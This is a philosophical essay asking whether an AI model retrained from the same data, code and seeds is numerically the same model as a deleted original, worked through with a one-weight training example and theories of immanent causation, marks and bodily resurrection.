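# Whether a shared causal origin in data and recipe makes a retrained AI model the same model

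## Retraining from the same recipe, and the identity question it raises

A trained AI model is physically a list of stored numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. If a developer deletes every copy of the weights, there is nothing left to run. But the developer may still have the training data, a record of the order in which the program read it, the code and the settings. With enough computing power, the developer can use these to repeat the training and get a new set of weights, which may be very close or even identical to the old ones.

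Is the result the old model or a new model that resembles it? The two have the same causes, but no state of the old model helped to produce the new one. Philosophers have long argued about related questions, such as whether a person who is resurrected is the same person or a replica. Few writers have asked about retrained models, so an answer must mostly be inferred from theories built for people, bodies and ordinary objects.

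### A training run with one weight

Real training runs are too big to follow by hand, but training a model with a single weight, *w*, involves the same essential steps. In this example, the goal is to bring *w* close to 3. The program measures the error, called the loss, as (*w* − 3)². It starts with *w* at 0, and at each step it calculates the slope of the loss, 2(*w* − 3), multiplies it by a learning rate of 0.25, and subtracts the result from *w*.

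The slope starts at −6, so the first step adds 1.5 and *w* becomes 1.5. The slope is now −3, so the second step adds 0.75 and *w* becomes 2.25. The third step adds 0.375 and *w* becomes 2.625. The run stops there, and 2.625 is the trained model.

The recipe is everything needed to repeat this run: the data (the number 3), the code (the update rule), the settings (the learning rate and the number of steps), and the starting value. Large models start from random weights, but the randomness is repeatable. A program gives its random-number generator a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same choices each time. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained small language models with 124 million weights, and the seed fixed both the starting weights and the order of the data. In the one-weight run, a different seed might give a starting value of 1, and the three steps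 would then lead to 2, 2.5 and 2.75.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. Writing 2.25 to disk after the second step makes a checkpoint, and so does writing 2.625 at the end. Each of Speck and Shepard's runs took 9,536 steps and saved 191 checkpoints.

The full recipe for a real model includes more than code, data, settings and seeds. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists other factors that jointly determine the trained model with these: the random numbers the program actually drew (which can depend on how the work was spread over many machines), the software down to the compiler, and the hardware down to the chip design and driver. A developer who kept "the recipe" may well have kept only some of these.

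Engineers usually use "retraining" to mean an update, often on new data, that keeps a system accurate as conditions change, and *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses the word this way. The identity question concerns a narrower sense, which is running the old recipe from the beginning without any of the original's saved weights. Loading the 2.25 checkpoint and taking the last step also leads to 2.625, but that is not retraining in the narrow sense because it starts from weights saved from the original.

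### A chain and a fork

The alternative to retraining a model is restoring it by copying its saved weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic repeats the commitment in *Model deprecations*, the page where it announces retirements, and adds that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. A developer that had kept only its recipes could also promise to keep past models recoverable, but only if retraining brings the same model back.

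Restoring a model from a file creates a causal chain from the old weights to the new ones. A weight of 2.625 on the old machine caused the file to hold 2.625, which later caused a new machine to hold 2.625.

Retraining is a causal fork, since the recipe caused the old weights and later, separately, caused the new ones. Neither set of weights affected the other; they match because they have a common cause.

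Suppose someone had changed the finished weight from 2.625 to 2.6 after the training but before the deletion. A copy saved after that change would restore 2.6, but retraining would still give 2.625, because nothing that happened to the old model after its training can affect the new one through the recipe. Many philosophers think this difference settles whether the retrained model is the same model, because they hold that a thing persists only if its earlier stages help to produce its later ones, a relation they call immanent causation.

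### Two senses of "same"

"The same model" can mean a qualitatively identical model or a numerically identical one, a standard distinction explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005). Things are qualitatively identical when they are exactly alike, and numerically identical when they are one and the same thing. Two new copies of a paperback may be exactly alike, but they are still two books. A pan that was cold this morning and is hot now is still the same pan, even though it has changed.

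Being exactly alike doesn't obviously make two things one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* describes Max Black's 1952 example of a universe that contains only two indistinguishable spheres, and philosophers still dispute whether such a universe is possible. The case of models doesn't depend on that dispute, because models are stored on different disks and have different histories.

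Being unlike doesn't settle the question either. By a principle called Leibniz's Law, if *a* is *b*, then whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. That may seem to rule out any identity between an old model with a weight of 2.625 and a new one with 2.7. But the pan was cold and is hot, and if one pan can have different temperatures at different times, it takes a further argument to show that one model cannot have different weights at different times. (Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little more, changes the weights, and people often go on speaking of the same model.)

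The word "model" is a second source of ambiguity. In *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman imagines leaving a note that says "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note has two words if one counts types, which are repeatable patterns, and four if one counts tokens, which are particular occurrences of a pattern.

The same two counts apply to Speck and Shepard's experiment. To measure what a single training example does to a model, they ran the training four times with each of eight seeds, changing nothing between runs with the same seed until step 200. Just before that step, the four runs with a given seed had identical weights, and the weights differed from seed to seed. At that point there were 32 models counting tokens and eight counting types.

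Some philosophers use "model" for the type. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) survey proposals about which thing in a language model, if any, would be a mind. They use terms from David Chalmers, in which the model is an abstract function fixed by its architecture (the layout of the network) and its weights. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running that function, and a virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whichever machines do the computing. If "model" means the abstract function, retraining that produces the same weights with the same architecture gives the same model with no further argument, just as writing "homework" again gives the same word. The deletion would then have destroyed only copies.

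Two models with the same weights are the same type, but their shared recipe is irrelevant to that. On the usual view, types are abstract and have no causes, so a stranger who entered the same weights by luck would also have a model of that type. The harder question is about the particular model that one training run produced and the developer later deleted.

It is easy to confuse being the same array of weights with having equal numbers. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five language models on several definitions of what "I" refers to. One definition identified the model with its weights, "the specific tensor of trained parameters" (a tensor is an array of numbers). Anything that was that same tensor would be the model, and the model would end when the tensor no longer existed anywhere. The definition leaves open whether a retrained array with equal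 numbers would be that same tensor. If it would, retraining could bring the model back after it had ended. Otherwise, a retrained model would be a different model even if all its numbers matched.

Models trained on the weights definition said that a second deployment identical to their own was also them in 70% of responses, compared with fewer than 1% for untrained models. This is evidence about what models can learn to say, but hardly about whether there is one model or two.

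### The recipe principle

The claim under test can now have an exact form:

> **Recipe principle.** If models A and B each result from running the same recipe, then they are numerically the same model.

According to this principle, a shared recipe is sufficient for a retrained model to be the same model as the original, regardless of how much time passes between the runs, whether the original is gone, or how closely the weights agree. A single pair of distinct models produced from the same recipe would therefore refute the principle.

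The principle also covers more than the case of a deleted model. Suppose the developer runs the recipe on two machines at once. The principle implies that the results are one model, present in two places. Identity is also transitive (if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*), so if two retrained models are each the same model as the original, they are the same model as each other.

Under the principle, a shared recipe is sufficient for being the same model, but not necessary. A model restored from a file might be the same model even though no one reran the recipe. Someone who thinks retraining can preserve a model's identity could also make the weaker claim that the same recipe is enough only when the weights match exactly, or only when no other copy exists. That claim could be true even if the recipe principle is false, but identity would then depend partly on something other than the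 recipe.

### Three cases

Restoring a checkpoint copies the old weights, so a causal chain links them to the new ones. Most people would say without much thought that the model is back.

*Retraining that yields a similar model* is the usual result of following a published recipe. *TabOmics* (2026), which presents a pair of models for biological data, comes with the recorded settings and seeds of the original runs, but rerunning the recipes does not reproduce the released weights bit for bit. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that, in one set of experiments, seeded reruns of a single configuration differed by up to about 0.02 nats, a unit used to measure a language model's prediction error. The usual cause is rounding, which varies with the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In the one-weight run, a machine that kept a single decimal place and rounded halves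 upward would go from 1.5 to 2.3 to 2.7 instead of reaching 2.625.

*Retraining that yields the same bits* is rarer, but it does happen. "Bitwise-identical" weights are equal in every stored binary digit. Speck and Shepard compared digital fingerprints of the weights at step 199 and found that all four runs with a given seed matched, across two machines. No run used another's weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, built a larger model, with 1.61 billion weights, so that anyone can replay any step of its training on ordinary hardware and get exactly the published result. Replaying one late step requires saved weights, so it isn't retraining, but the same methods would let a full rerun produce the same bits.

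Whether the principle covers both retraining cases depends on what counts as the *same* recipe. If the recipe includes the hardware's exact arithmetic, a rerun that rounds differently follows a slightly different recipe, and the principle doesn't apply to it. If the recipe is only what a developer would normally write down, the principle covers both cases and implies that the merely similar model is also the original. A defender of the principle has to choose one of these definitions, and the second is much riskier.

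*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, an AI safety essay written with problems such as collusion between AI systems in mind, distinguishes "pretrain identity", which requires models to come from the same pretraining run, from "parameter identity", which requires identical weights. (Pretraining is the long first phase of training.) The essay does not discuss retraining, but its definitions can be applied to it. A restored model is the same as the original in both senses, and a retrained model that is merely similar is different in both. A retrained model with bit-for-bit identical weights has the same parameter identity as the original but a different pretrain identity, because it comes from a different pretraining run.

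### The views in dispute

On one long-standing view, a thing persists only if its earlier states help cause its later ones, so a retrained model is a new model, however exactly it matches the original. Some philosophers who defend bodily resurrection accept that a thing can stop existing and later exist again, but they usually require its last stage before the gap to help cause its first stage after it. Others hold that a shared origin can be enough, which is the idea behind the recipe principle.

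On other views, the cause of the weights does not settle the question, because being the same model means something else, such as having the same pattern of weights or pursuing the same goal. Hao and Ho note that deleting a checkpoint can then count as destruction, continuation or no loss at all, depending on what "I" refers to.

These camps also disagree about whether a bit-for-bit match adds anything that close resemblance lacks, and about whether a recorded recipe is as free of the original model's influence as the picture of a fork implies.

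## The view that a thing's later states must be caused by its earlier ones

A mug left on a desk overnight will usually be there in the morning, with the same chip in its rim. The desk helps keep it there, but the mug's own earlier state matters too, since it has a chip this morning because it had one last night. Philosophers who make immanent causation a condition of persistence think the later states of every lasting physical thing depend on its earlier ones in this way.

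W. E. Johnson, a Cambridge logician, gave the classic discussion of this sort of causation in the third part of *Logic* (1924). When a bat hits a ball, one lasting thing acts on another, which Johnson called transeunt causation. When the ball flies on, its earlier states produce its later ones, which he called immanent causation. Later philosophers turned this distinction into a condition on persistence. Armstrong's "Identity Through Time" (1980) held that a thing's earlier phases are always part of the cause of its later ones. Sydney Shoemaker's "Identity, Properties, and Causality" (1979) and Chris Swoyer's "Causation and Identity" (1984) belong to the same line of thought.

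The rival idea was that a thing persists by tracing an unbroken path through space and time, with each stage much like the last. Armstrong thought the path was only a visible sign of an underlying causal relation. Swoyer cited a suggestion from physics that matter falling into a black hole might come out somewhere far away without crossing the space between. Perhaps this never happens, but it seems intelligible, and if the matter that comes out is the matter that went in, an unbroken path can't be what makes it the same.

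### Zimmerman's principle

Zimmerman (1999), in *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival*, gives the requirement an exact form, which he labels (IC). Slightly reworded, it is:

> **(IC)** Necessarily, if a physical object persists throughout an open stretch of time, then at every instant *t* in that stretch, the object's stages during some interval leading up to *t* are among the causes of its stage at *t*.

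"Necessarily" makes (IC) a claim about what persisting is, so an imaginary case can count against it as well as a real one. "Physical object" limits its scope. (IC) doesn't apply to "the model" if that means an abstract pattern of weights, but it does apply to the weights from one training run as they physically exist, stored as electric charge in a memory chip or as magnetised spots on a disk.

Zimmerman defines a stage as the event of an object's having, at one time, all the intrinsic properties it has then. Being round is intrinsic, for example, but being near a door isn't, because it depends on the door. The definition is neutral on whether a thing has temporal parts, as a road has stretches, or is wholly present at each moment, so philosophers on either side can accept (IC).

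Zimmerman refers to intervals because time seems to be continuous. No moment comes immediately before noon, just as no number comes immediately before 3, so he can't require each stage to come from "the previous one". Instead, he requires that the stages in some stretch before noon, however short, together helped to cause the stage at noon. An open stretch doesn't include its endpoints, so a thing's first moment, which has no earlier stages to depend on, is exempt.

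The phrase "among its causes" allows for outside causes too. The most common memory chips leak charge, so a circuit has to read each cell and write its value back many times a second. A weight of 2.625 in such a chip depends on the circuit and the power supply, but it also depends on the chip having held 2.625 a moment earlier, which is enough to satisfy (IC).

The principle gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for persistence. A clone grows from its parent's body but is not its parent, so a causal chain can connect two different things.

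Zimmerman doesn't discuss AI models, but (IC) can be applied to them. Suppose a developer runs the old recipe on a second machine, and the run finishes at exactly noon, when the developer deletes the original. A single model that survived the swap would have the old weights until noon and the new weights from then on. Before and after noon, the weights at each instant depend on the weights just before. But the weights at noon come from the last step of the second run, and no part of the old model's history helped to cause them. (IC) has to hold at every instant, so its failure at noon means that no single model spans the swap. If time passes between the deletion and the rerun, (IC) alone doesn't cover the gap, but Zimmerman adds a matching condition that the last stage before a gap must help to cause the first stage after it.

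### The annihilator and the creator

This matters only if (IC) is true. In the best-known argument for it, Shoemaker imagined one machine that annihilates things and another that creates them. Armstrong told a similar story with gods, and Zimmerman with demons. One of Zimmerman's demons destroys a man. At the same instant the other demon, acting independently, creates a man in the same spot with a matching body and memories, purely by luck.

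An onlooker would see one man standing still, because the stages form an unbroken path and each is just like the last. But the second man would have appeared there even if the first had never lived, so Zimmerman concludes that the first man died and something else took his place.

If that is right, an unbroken path and perfect resemblance are not enough for persistence, even together. Vander Laan, in *Persistence and Divine Conservation*, argues that every theory of persistence should explain how lasting differs from instant replacement by an exact duplicate. The difference can't be location, mass, shape or mental state, since the duplicate matches the original in all of these. Causal dependence is an obvious candidate.

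A different argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on luck. It involves two identical spheres of perfectly uniform matter, with no particles or marks, one spinning and the other still. At any single moment the spheres look alike, and they seem to differ only in which later bit of matter is the same as a given bit now. In the spinning sphere, the bit now on the east side will soon be on the west side. Neither resemblance nor an unbroken path can settle which bit is which, because every bit resembles every other and one can trace unbroken paths through uniform matter in any direction.

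Lewis (1999), in *Zimmerman and the Spinning Sphere*, traces discussion of this problem back to C. D. Broad in 1925. He thinks causation solves it, because the lines of causal dependence are helical in the spinning sphere and straight in the still one. He also thinks that, for anyone who believes in temporal parts, "causal glue" is the most important thing uniting a thing's successive stages.

Models with equal weights present a similar problem. If two servers hold bitwise-identical models at eleven o'clock and still do at noon, comparing weights can't show which noon model continues which earlier one. But the model on the first server at noon clearly continues the one that was there at eleven, because the charges in that server's memory depend on the charges that were there before.

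### A match that is no coincidence

The two demons are a poor analogy for retraining because their match is luck. If each of the 124 million weights in one of Speck and Shepard's models takes 16 bits, a device that wrote bits at random would have about one chance in 2 to the power of two billion of producing a given set of weights. When a rerun ends in the same bits, the recipe explains the match, not luck.

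A defender of the recipe principle could therefore reply that perhaps the second man is a mere replacement because nothing explains why he is like the first, and that if something did, there would be no case for calling him a replacement. The argument from the demons doesn't rule this out, because its example removes both the causal tie between the stages and any reason for the match, while retraining removes only the tie.

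The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* gives a test for a common cause that goes back to Hans Reichenbach. The two events happen together more often than they would by chance, but once we take their common cause into account, neither makes the other any more likely. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to choose 0 or 1 as the starting value for the one-weight run, records the result, and trains twice from the record. A start of 0 leads to 2.625 and a start of 1 leads to 2.75, so each run has a probability of 1/2 of ending at 2.625. If the runs were independent, the probability that both end there would be 1/4, but it is 1/2. Once we know the start was 0, we can be certain that each run ends at 2.625, so learning the result of one tells us nothing more about the other.

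Unfortunately, the probabilities would be exactly the same if the developer had trained once and copied the result. When every step is certain, the statistics don't show whether the two models share a cause (a fork) or one caused the other (a chain).

Being able to predict a thing's later states from its earlier ones also doesn't show that the earlier ones caused them. In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Bertrand Russell called a series of events a causal line if we can infer something about some of the events from others without knowing about their surroundings. He thought the identity of a person or a table over time consisted in such a line. Suppose a developer deletes a model every night and retrains it every morning. Anyone who watches for a week can predict tomorrow's weights from today's, so the series seems to be a causal line by Russell's definition, although no model in it affects the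 next. Phil Dowe thinks Russell's notion does capture immanent causation but fails to separate causal processes from pseudo-processes, which only look causal.

### Marks and moving spots

Wesley Salmon's standard example of a pseudo-process is the spot of light cast on the wall of a circular building by a spotlight rotating at its center. The spot keeps its shape and moves smoothly and predictably around the wall. With a strong enough lamp and a distant enough wall, it could move faster than light, which no causal process can do.

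Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, contrasts the spot of light moving across a wall with a pulse of light travelling from the lamp to the wall. If someone puts a red filter in the path of the pulse, the pulse turns red and stays red until it reaches the wall. If someone holds a red filter against the wall, the spot turns red as it passes but is white again a moment later. The spot doesn't carry the mark forward as the pulse does, because the light at each place on the wall comes from the lamp and not from the light at the previous place.

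The spot's successive appearances match because they all come from one lamp, a common cause that the demon case lacked, but no appearance produces the next. The daily retrained model is very similar. Each morning's weights come from the recipe and not from the previous day's weights, so an adjustment that someone makes on Tuesday is gone by Wednesday.

The same test works on a single retraining. If someone changes the finished weight in the one-weight run, that change is a mark. Restoring the model from a copy saved after the change preserves the mark, but retraining it from the same data and recipe does not.

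Salmon first defined a causal process as one that can transmit marks, but Nancy Cartwright pointed out a problem to him. Someone might put a red lens on the lamp just before the filter at the wall turned the spot red. The spot would then turn red at the filter and stay red all the way round, as if it had carried the mark, but it would have been red from then on even without the filter.

The same trick works on the toy run if one person changes the old weight to 2.7 while another changes the recorded starting value from 0 to 0.6. The three training steps then give 1.8, 2.4 and 2.7, so retraining appears to have preserved the change to the old weight. The table shows what each method returns, assuming that the file was saved after any change to the old weight.

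| Change made before the deletion | Restoring returns | Retraining returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.625 | 2.625 |
| Old weight set to 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.625 |
| Recorded starting value set to 0.6 | 2.625 | 2.7 |
| Both | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The two methods agree in the last row, but the middle rows show that they do so for different reasons. The restored weight depends only on the old weight, while the retrained weight depends only on the recipe.

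To deal with Cartwright's case, Salmon had to add that the spot would have stayed white if nobody had marked it. Philip Kitcher replied that the account then rested entirely on such "what if" claims and didn't need processes. Salmon eventually stopped defining causal processes by marks and adopted Dowe's proposal that they are the processes that carry conserved quantities, such as energy or electric charge. But he kept marking as a practical way to trace them, as doctors do with radioactive tracers.

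The argument about retraining doesn't need Salmon's definition. It can rest on the claim that if someone set the old model's finished weights by hand to any values and left the recipe alone, the retrained weights would be no different. This version also avoids a problem with memory chips. Salmon's original definition covered only processes that would stay the same without outside interactions, which excludes a leaky chip that needs constant refreshing.

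"What if" tests are known to have a weakness in that they can miss a real cause when a backup would have produced the same result. For example, a restoring program might copy an old weight of 2.625 but would have substituted 2.625 if the old weight had been anything else. The restored value came from the old weight, even though changing the old weight would have made no difference. Retraining doesn't have this problem because the training program never reads the old weights, so there is no causal link from them for a backup to hide.

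Within each run, earlier weights do affect later ones. If someone changes the weight in the first run from 1.5 to 1.6 after the first step, the next two steps give 2.3 and 2.65 instead of 2.25 and 2.625. Training halves the mark at each step, from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025, but still passes it on. The same is true within the second run, but a change in one run doesn't affect the other. So the original and the retrained model each have their own immanent causation, which makes them more like two pulses of light from the same lamp than like a single pulse.

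### Are spots of light things that last?

Someone could accept these claims about causation and still doubt that they settle anything about identity. People say that the same spot moved round the wall, and that a shadow grew longer over the afternoon. If spots and shadows persist, then some things persist without immanent causation, and a model might be one of them.

A supporter of (IC) can reply that spots and shadows aren't physical objects in the relevant sense. When a spot moves, different bits of wall light up in turn, and we count them as one thing for convenience. That reply is fair, but it means the mark test alone can't establish that the retrained model is a different model. The test shows only that no causal process runs from the old model to the retrained one. The conclusion also requires that a model be an object like a mug rather than a shadow. This is hard to deny for a particular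 set of charges in a particular chip, but less obvious for whatever people have in mind when they say they miss an old chatbot.

Many believers in temporal parts hold that any collection of things makes up a further thing, so they can count all the stages of the old model and the retrained model as parts of a single object. Vander Laan answers the parallel claim about people by saying that such an object exists but is a sum of two people rather than one person. The causal requirement then becomes a requirement for being one person. The same answer seems available for models, since a sum of two models needn't be a model.

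Pruss (2007), in *Processes, Marks and Light-Spots*, argues that a spot of light can carry a mark after all. If a light-loving beetle is placed on a slowly moving spot, it will follow the spot along the wall, so the spot acquires a beetle and keeps it. Two experimenters could even use beetles in the spot to send each other messages. This is a good counterexample to defining a causal process by its ability to carry a mark. But the beetle is itself a causal process, and Pruss accepts that the spot together with its beetle is one too. Similarly, if an engineer logged every manual change to a model's old weights and repeated the changes after retraining, the 2.7 would survive because the log would provide a real causal route from the old model to the new one.

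Philosophers also dispute whether a route of that kind is good enough. Zimmerman, following Peter van Inwagen's account of living things, doubts that a living body could persist through being turned into a blueprint or sent through a *Star Trek* transporter, while Derek Parfit argued that any cause would do for what matters in survival. A saved file is much like a blueprint, so someone as strict about models as van Inwagen is about bodies might regard a restored model as a replica too. That would weaken the case that a restored model is the same model, but it wouldn't help the case for a retrained one, which lacks even the looser causal tie that a saved file provides.

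### Denying that identity needs a causal tie

The most direct objection comes from Kolak and Martin (1987), who deny in *Personal Identity and Causality: Becoming Unglued* that identity requires a causal connection between a thing's earlier and later stages.

One could defend that denial by rejecting the verdict on the two demons. The man who stands there afterwards has the same body, memories and plans as before, in the same place, without a moment's interruption. Neither he nor anyone else can detect that anything has happened. One could therefore conclude that he survived by extraordinary luck.

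If likeness and position are enough for survival, it becomes hard to describe any case in which an exact duplicate instantly replaces someone, yet such a replacement seems possible. If likeness alone is enough, a perfect double who appeared by chance a thousand years later in another galaxy would have the same claim to be that person. Some people will accept these consequences. The argument for (IC) rests on judgements about strange cases, and someone can reject those judgements without contradicting themselves.

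Vander Laan, whose interest is theological, looks for ways to reject the causal requirement while keeping a difference between persistence and replacement. Some believers hold that God alone causes each created thing to exist at every moment, a doctrine that Jonathan Edwards defended in 1758. If a thing's later existence must also depend on its earlier existence, then nothing except God persists. God would cause each state of a created thing as the lamp causes each state of the spotlight. Anyone who accepts the doctrine and also thinks that ordinary objects like mugs persist has to reject or weaken the causal requirement.

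One weaker version requires a thing's earlier states to help cause its later character, but not its later existence. On this version, God makes the apple exist tomorrow, but its firmness today helps to cause its firmness tomorrow. Vander Laan finds this consistent but poorly motivated. A retrained model would still fail the requirement, because the values of the old model's weights have no influence on the values of the new model's weights.

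Another proposal is that a thing persists if God decrees that *it* shall continue, and is replaced by a duplicate if God decrees only that something similar shall exist. Vander Laan finds no decisive objection to this. In a secular version, the developer's intention might determine whether a retrained model is the old model or a successor. But then two developers could run the same recipe with different intentions, and one would get the old model back while the other got a successor. The recipe principle rules this out.

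One could also hold that nothing informative can be said about what distinguishes persistence from replacement. Vander Laan sees little in favour of this view, given how many philosophers find the causal requirement plausible. He distinguishes it from a more modest view, associated with Trenton Merricks, that no informative conditions are both necessary and sufficient for persistence. Someone who holds the modest view can still think a causal tie is necessary. If the stronger view is right, the retrained model might be the original for all anyone can show, but we would have no reason to think that a shared recipe made it so.

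Kolak and Martin's position therefore both helps and undermines the recipe principle. If identity needs no causal tie, then (IC) is false and the case against retraining loses its main premise. But a shared recipe is also a causal tie, through a common source, so identity wouldn't need that either. A model whose weights came out right by luck would then be as good a candidate for being the old model as one produced by carefully rerunning the original training. Anyone who thinks the recipe matters has to hold that identity depends on causes, and then explain why a cause outside the model can play the role that (IC) reserves for the model's own earlier stages.

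## Resurrection accounts that allow a gap in existence

Christian materialists, who think people are purely physical, face a problem much like the one about retraining. They believe that the dead will live again, but bodies burn or decay, so God will have to produce, centuries later, a living body that matches the old one. The match will come from God, who is outside the body, as a recipe is outside a model. Materialists therefore have to explain whether the new person would be the one who died or a replica. Christians who believe in souls can answer that the soul never stopped existing. A deleted model leaves nothing like a soul behind, so the debate among materialists is the closer parallel.

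Most of these philosophers don't think the gap itself is the problem. John Locke held that nothing can have two beginnings of existence. Zimmerman points out that this is trivially true if it means nothing has two earliest moments, but far from obvious if it means nothing can stop existing and then exist again. Merricks (2001), in *How to Live Forever without Saving your Soul*, imagines a time machine whose passenger presses a button, vanishes and reappears years later. He also mentions a watch that arguably ceases to exist when taken apart for cleaning and exists again when reassembled. Perhaps neither could happen, but neither is absurd in the way a round square is. The harder problem is what has to connect the thing before the gap with the thing after it.

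### The burned manuscript

In *The Possibility of Resurrection* (first published in 1978), van Inwagen imagines monks who claim to own a manuscript in St Augustine's handwriting. They admit that it burned in 457, but say that God re-created it in 458. Van Inwagen replies that not even an omnipotent being could do that. God could make a perfect copy, but it would be a different object, because Augustine died in 430 and so never wrote on pages that first existed in 458.

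Reusing the old matter wouldn't help. *Possibility of resurrection* (2012) summarises a version in which a monk explains that God gathered the manuscript's atoms and put them back where they had been. Van Inwagen's objection is clearest for a human body, in a passage that Zimmerman quotes. A living man's atoms are arranged as they are because of the processes that make up his life, but if God reassembles them after a cremation, a miracle causes the same arrangement.

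Reassembly also produces too many candidates, because a body replaces its atoms over the years. *The resurrection of the dead*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides, quotes a later passage in which van Inwagen supposes that God reassembles both the atoms that compose him now and those that will compose him at death. If the two sets don't overlap, there could be two men with equal claims to be van Inwagen. They can't both be him, so he concludes that neither would be. Van Inwagen agrees that God would never do this, but thinks it incoherent for a man's identity to depend on what happens to atoms other than his own.

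Van Inwagen's reasoning applies to AI models, even though he wasn't writing about them and his later metaphysics denies that there are any composite objects except living things, which rules out both manuscripts and models. When a rerun of the one-weight recipe ends at 2.625, the new chip holds that number because of the rerun, not because the old chip held it.

A defender of the recipe principle might object that God had no part in writing the first manuscript, whereas the recipe did produce the first model. But suppose Augustine wrote a page, lost it in a fire, and then wrote the same words again with the same pen. He would be the common cause of both pages, and the second might match the first in every stroke. I doubt anyone would say that the first page had come back.

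### Hick's replicas

John Hick, a British theologian, took the opposite view. In *Death and Eternal Life* (1976), he imagined a man who vanishes from a meeting in London just as an exact replica of him, memories included, appears at a meeting in New York. Hick thought we would have to call the man in New York the same person. He then changed the story so that the man dies in London instead of vanishing, and then so that the replica appears in another world, and he reached the same verdict both times. He put "replica" in quotation marks because, in his sense of the word, a replica can't coexist with its original or with a second replica.

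The University of Notre Dame slides treat Hick as relying on psychological continuity, the view that a later person with the dead person's memories is that person. But a God who could make one such person could make several. If having the memories is enough, each of them is the person who died, even though they are plainly different people. Merricks reprints notes from the 1720s in which Jonathan Edwards raised the same objection, imagining two beings with all his ideas, one in bliss and the other in torment, neither aware of the other. Hick's rule that there can be only one replica avoids the contradiction, but then whether a given replica is the person who died depends on whether God has made another.

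Hick's view gives less support to treating a retrained model as the same model than it first appears to. It does not require a process connecting the old body to the new one, but in his account God recreates the person as they were at the end of life, so the replica remembers the last day in London. Retraining repeats the model's original training, so it loses any later fine-tuning that the recipe doesn't cover. The human equivalent would be to repeat a woman's conception and upbringing in the hope that she would turn out the same.

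A retrained model might pass Hick's test if nothing had changed since the training run. But it would pass because it matched the original, and the recipe would only be a reliable way to produce that match.

### Two conditions for crossing a gap

Gap-inclusive accounts allow a thing to exist again after it has ceased to exist, usually on condition that something suitable links the two periods. David Hershenov argues in *The Metaphysical Problem of Intermittent Existence and the Possibility of Resurrection* (2003) that a human organism could cease to exist, perhaps through cremation, and later live again. Hasker (2011) reports in *Materialism and the Resurrection* that Hershenov has argued against the need for immanent causation and puts more weight on matter, because new particles normally become part of a body by joining particles already there.

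Kevin Corcoran gives causation a larger role. In 2001 he offered an account of survival without gaps in existence. His later book *Rethinking Human Nature* considers survival across a gap. According to Foster (2020), in *The Concluding Portion of Kevin Corcoran's "Rethinking Human Nature"*, Corcoran insists that a stage before the gap must be causally relevant to a stage after it.

Zimmerman's version is the most exact. He gives two conditions that a thing must meet to persist across a gap. Slightly reworded, and with labels added for convenience, they are:

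The contribution requirement is that the thing's last stage before the gap is a partial cause of its first stage after the gap. The no-stand-in requirement is that at no time during the gap do conditions exist that are sufficient by themselves for that first stage.

This wording applies to a thing that has a last moment of existence before the gap and a first moment after it. Because time is continuous, a thing could lack one or both of these moments, and Zimmerman says that similar conditions would cover those cases.

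Contribution plays the same role for gaps in existence that (IC) plays for unbroken stretches. The other condition is meant to exclude routes like the *Star Trek* transporter, which scans a body, stores its pattern in circuits and builds a new body from that pattern. The transporter satisfies Contribution because the scanned body's last stage is one of the causes of the new body. But once the pattern is stored, it and the machine are enough to produce the new body, so for a while the causal process runs entirely outside any living body. Zimmerman thinks that on van Inwagen's account of life, this breaks the connection between the two bodies.

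To satisfy both conditions, the last stage has to act directly on a later time, with nothing in between to carry its influence. Bertrand Russell discussed such "mnemic causation" in 1921 and saw no reason in principle why part of a cause couldn't have ceased to exist. The traditional objection is that a thing can't act where it isn't. Zimmerman answers that, if so, every cause would have to occur at the same time and place as its effect, and no process could spread. He adds that Alain Aspect's experiments in quantum physics suggest either faster-than-light signals or influences that cross a distance without passing through the space between. David Hume's theory of causation did require cause and effect to be next to each other, but Zimmerman thinks critics have refuted it, and most of the remaining theories allow a gap.

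For the one-weight model, such a jump would mean that the 2.625 stored on a chip before it was wiped directly caused a 2.625 on another chip a year later, with no file, log or recipe in between, and no computer works that way.

### Jumping out of the elevator

Van Inwagen suggested a way for materialists to avoid a gap in existence. God might remove each corpse, or at least its brain, at the moment of death and leave a lookalike in its place. The body then never stops existing, and God can revive it later. *Resurrecting van Inwagen's simulacrum* (2023) defends this as a serious possibility, but many philosophers have found it implausible. Zimmerman compares a fake dead brain to dinosaur bones that God planted to test our faith.

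His own proposal, the falling-elevator model, takes its name from cartoons in which a character survives a plunging elevator by jumping out just before it hits the ground. The dying body makes a similar jump:

1. Just before the body loses its living form, God gives each of its particles the power to produce two successors.
2. One successor appears exactly where the particle was. In effect, the particle stays put, and all these particles together form the corpse.
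3. The other successor appears far away, or far in the future. Each particle produces this successor at the same distance and in the same direction, so the new particles have the same arrangement as the old ones.
4. The distant set of particles is alive and the local set is dead. Only a living body can continue the organism's life, so the organism goes with the distant set.

If the distant set appears later, the organism stops existing for a time and still satisfies both conditions. The new body has its structure because the dying body had that structure, and nothing stores the structure in the intervening years.

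David Lewis objected that if the body reappears exactly as it was just before death, it will immediately die in heaven. Zimmerman replied that God could heal it at once, just as God could have healed it on earth a moment earlier.

A more serious difficulty is that the story works only if the local set is dead. If both sets were alive, the organism would have split into two equally good successors, and Zimmerman thinks it would then cease to exist. Timing also matters. If God had given a man's particles this power when he was twenty, and he went on living normally, the man on earth would still be the original because he was the earlier continuation, and the twenty-year-old who appeared later would be a replica. Philosophers call this a closest-continuer theory, meaning that whether a later thing is the original depends partly on what else exists.

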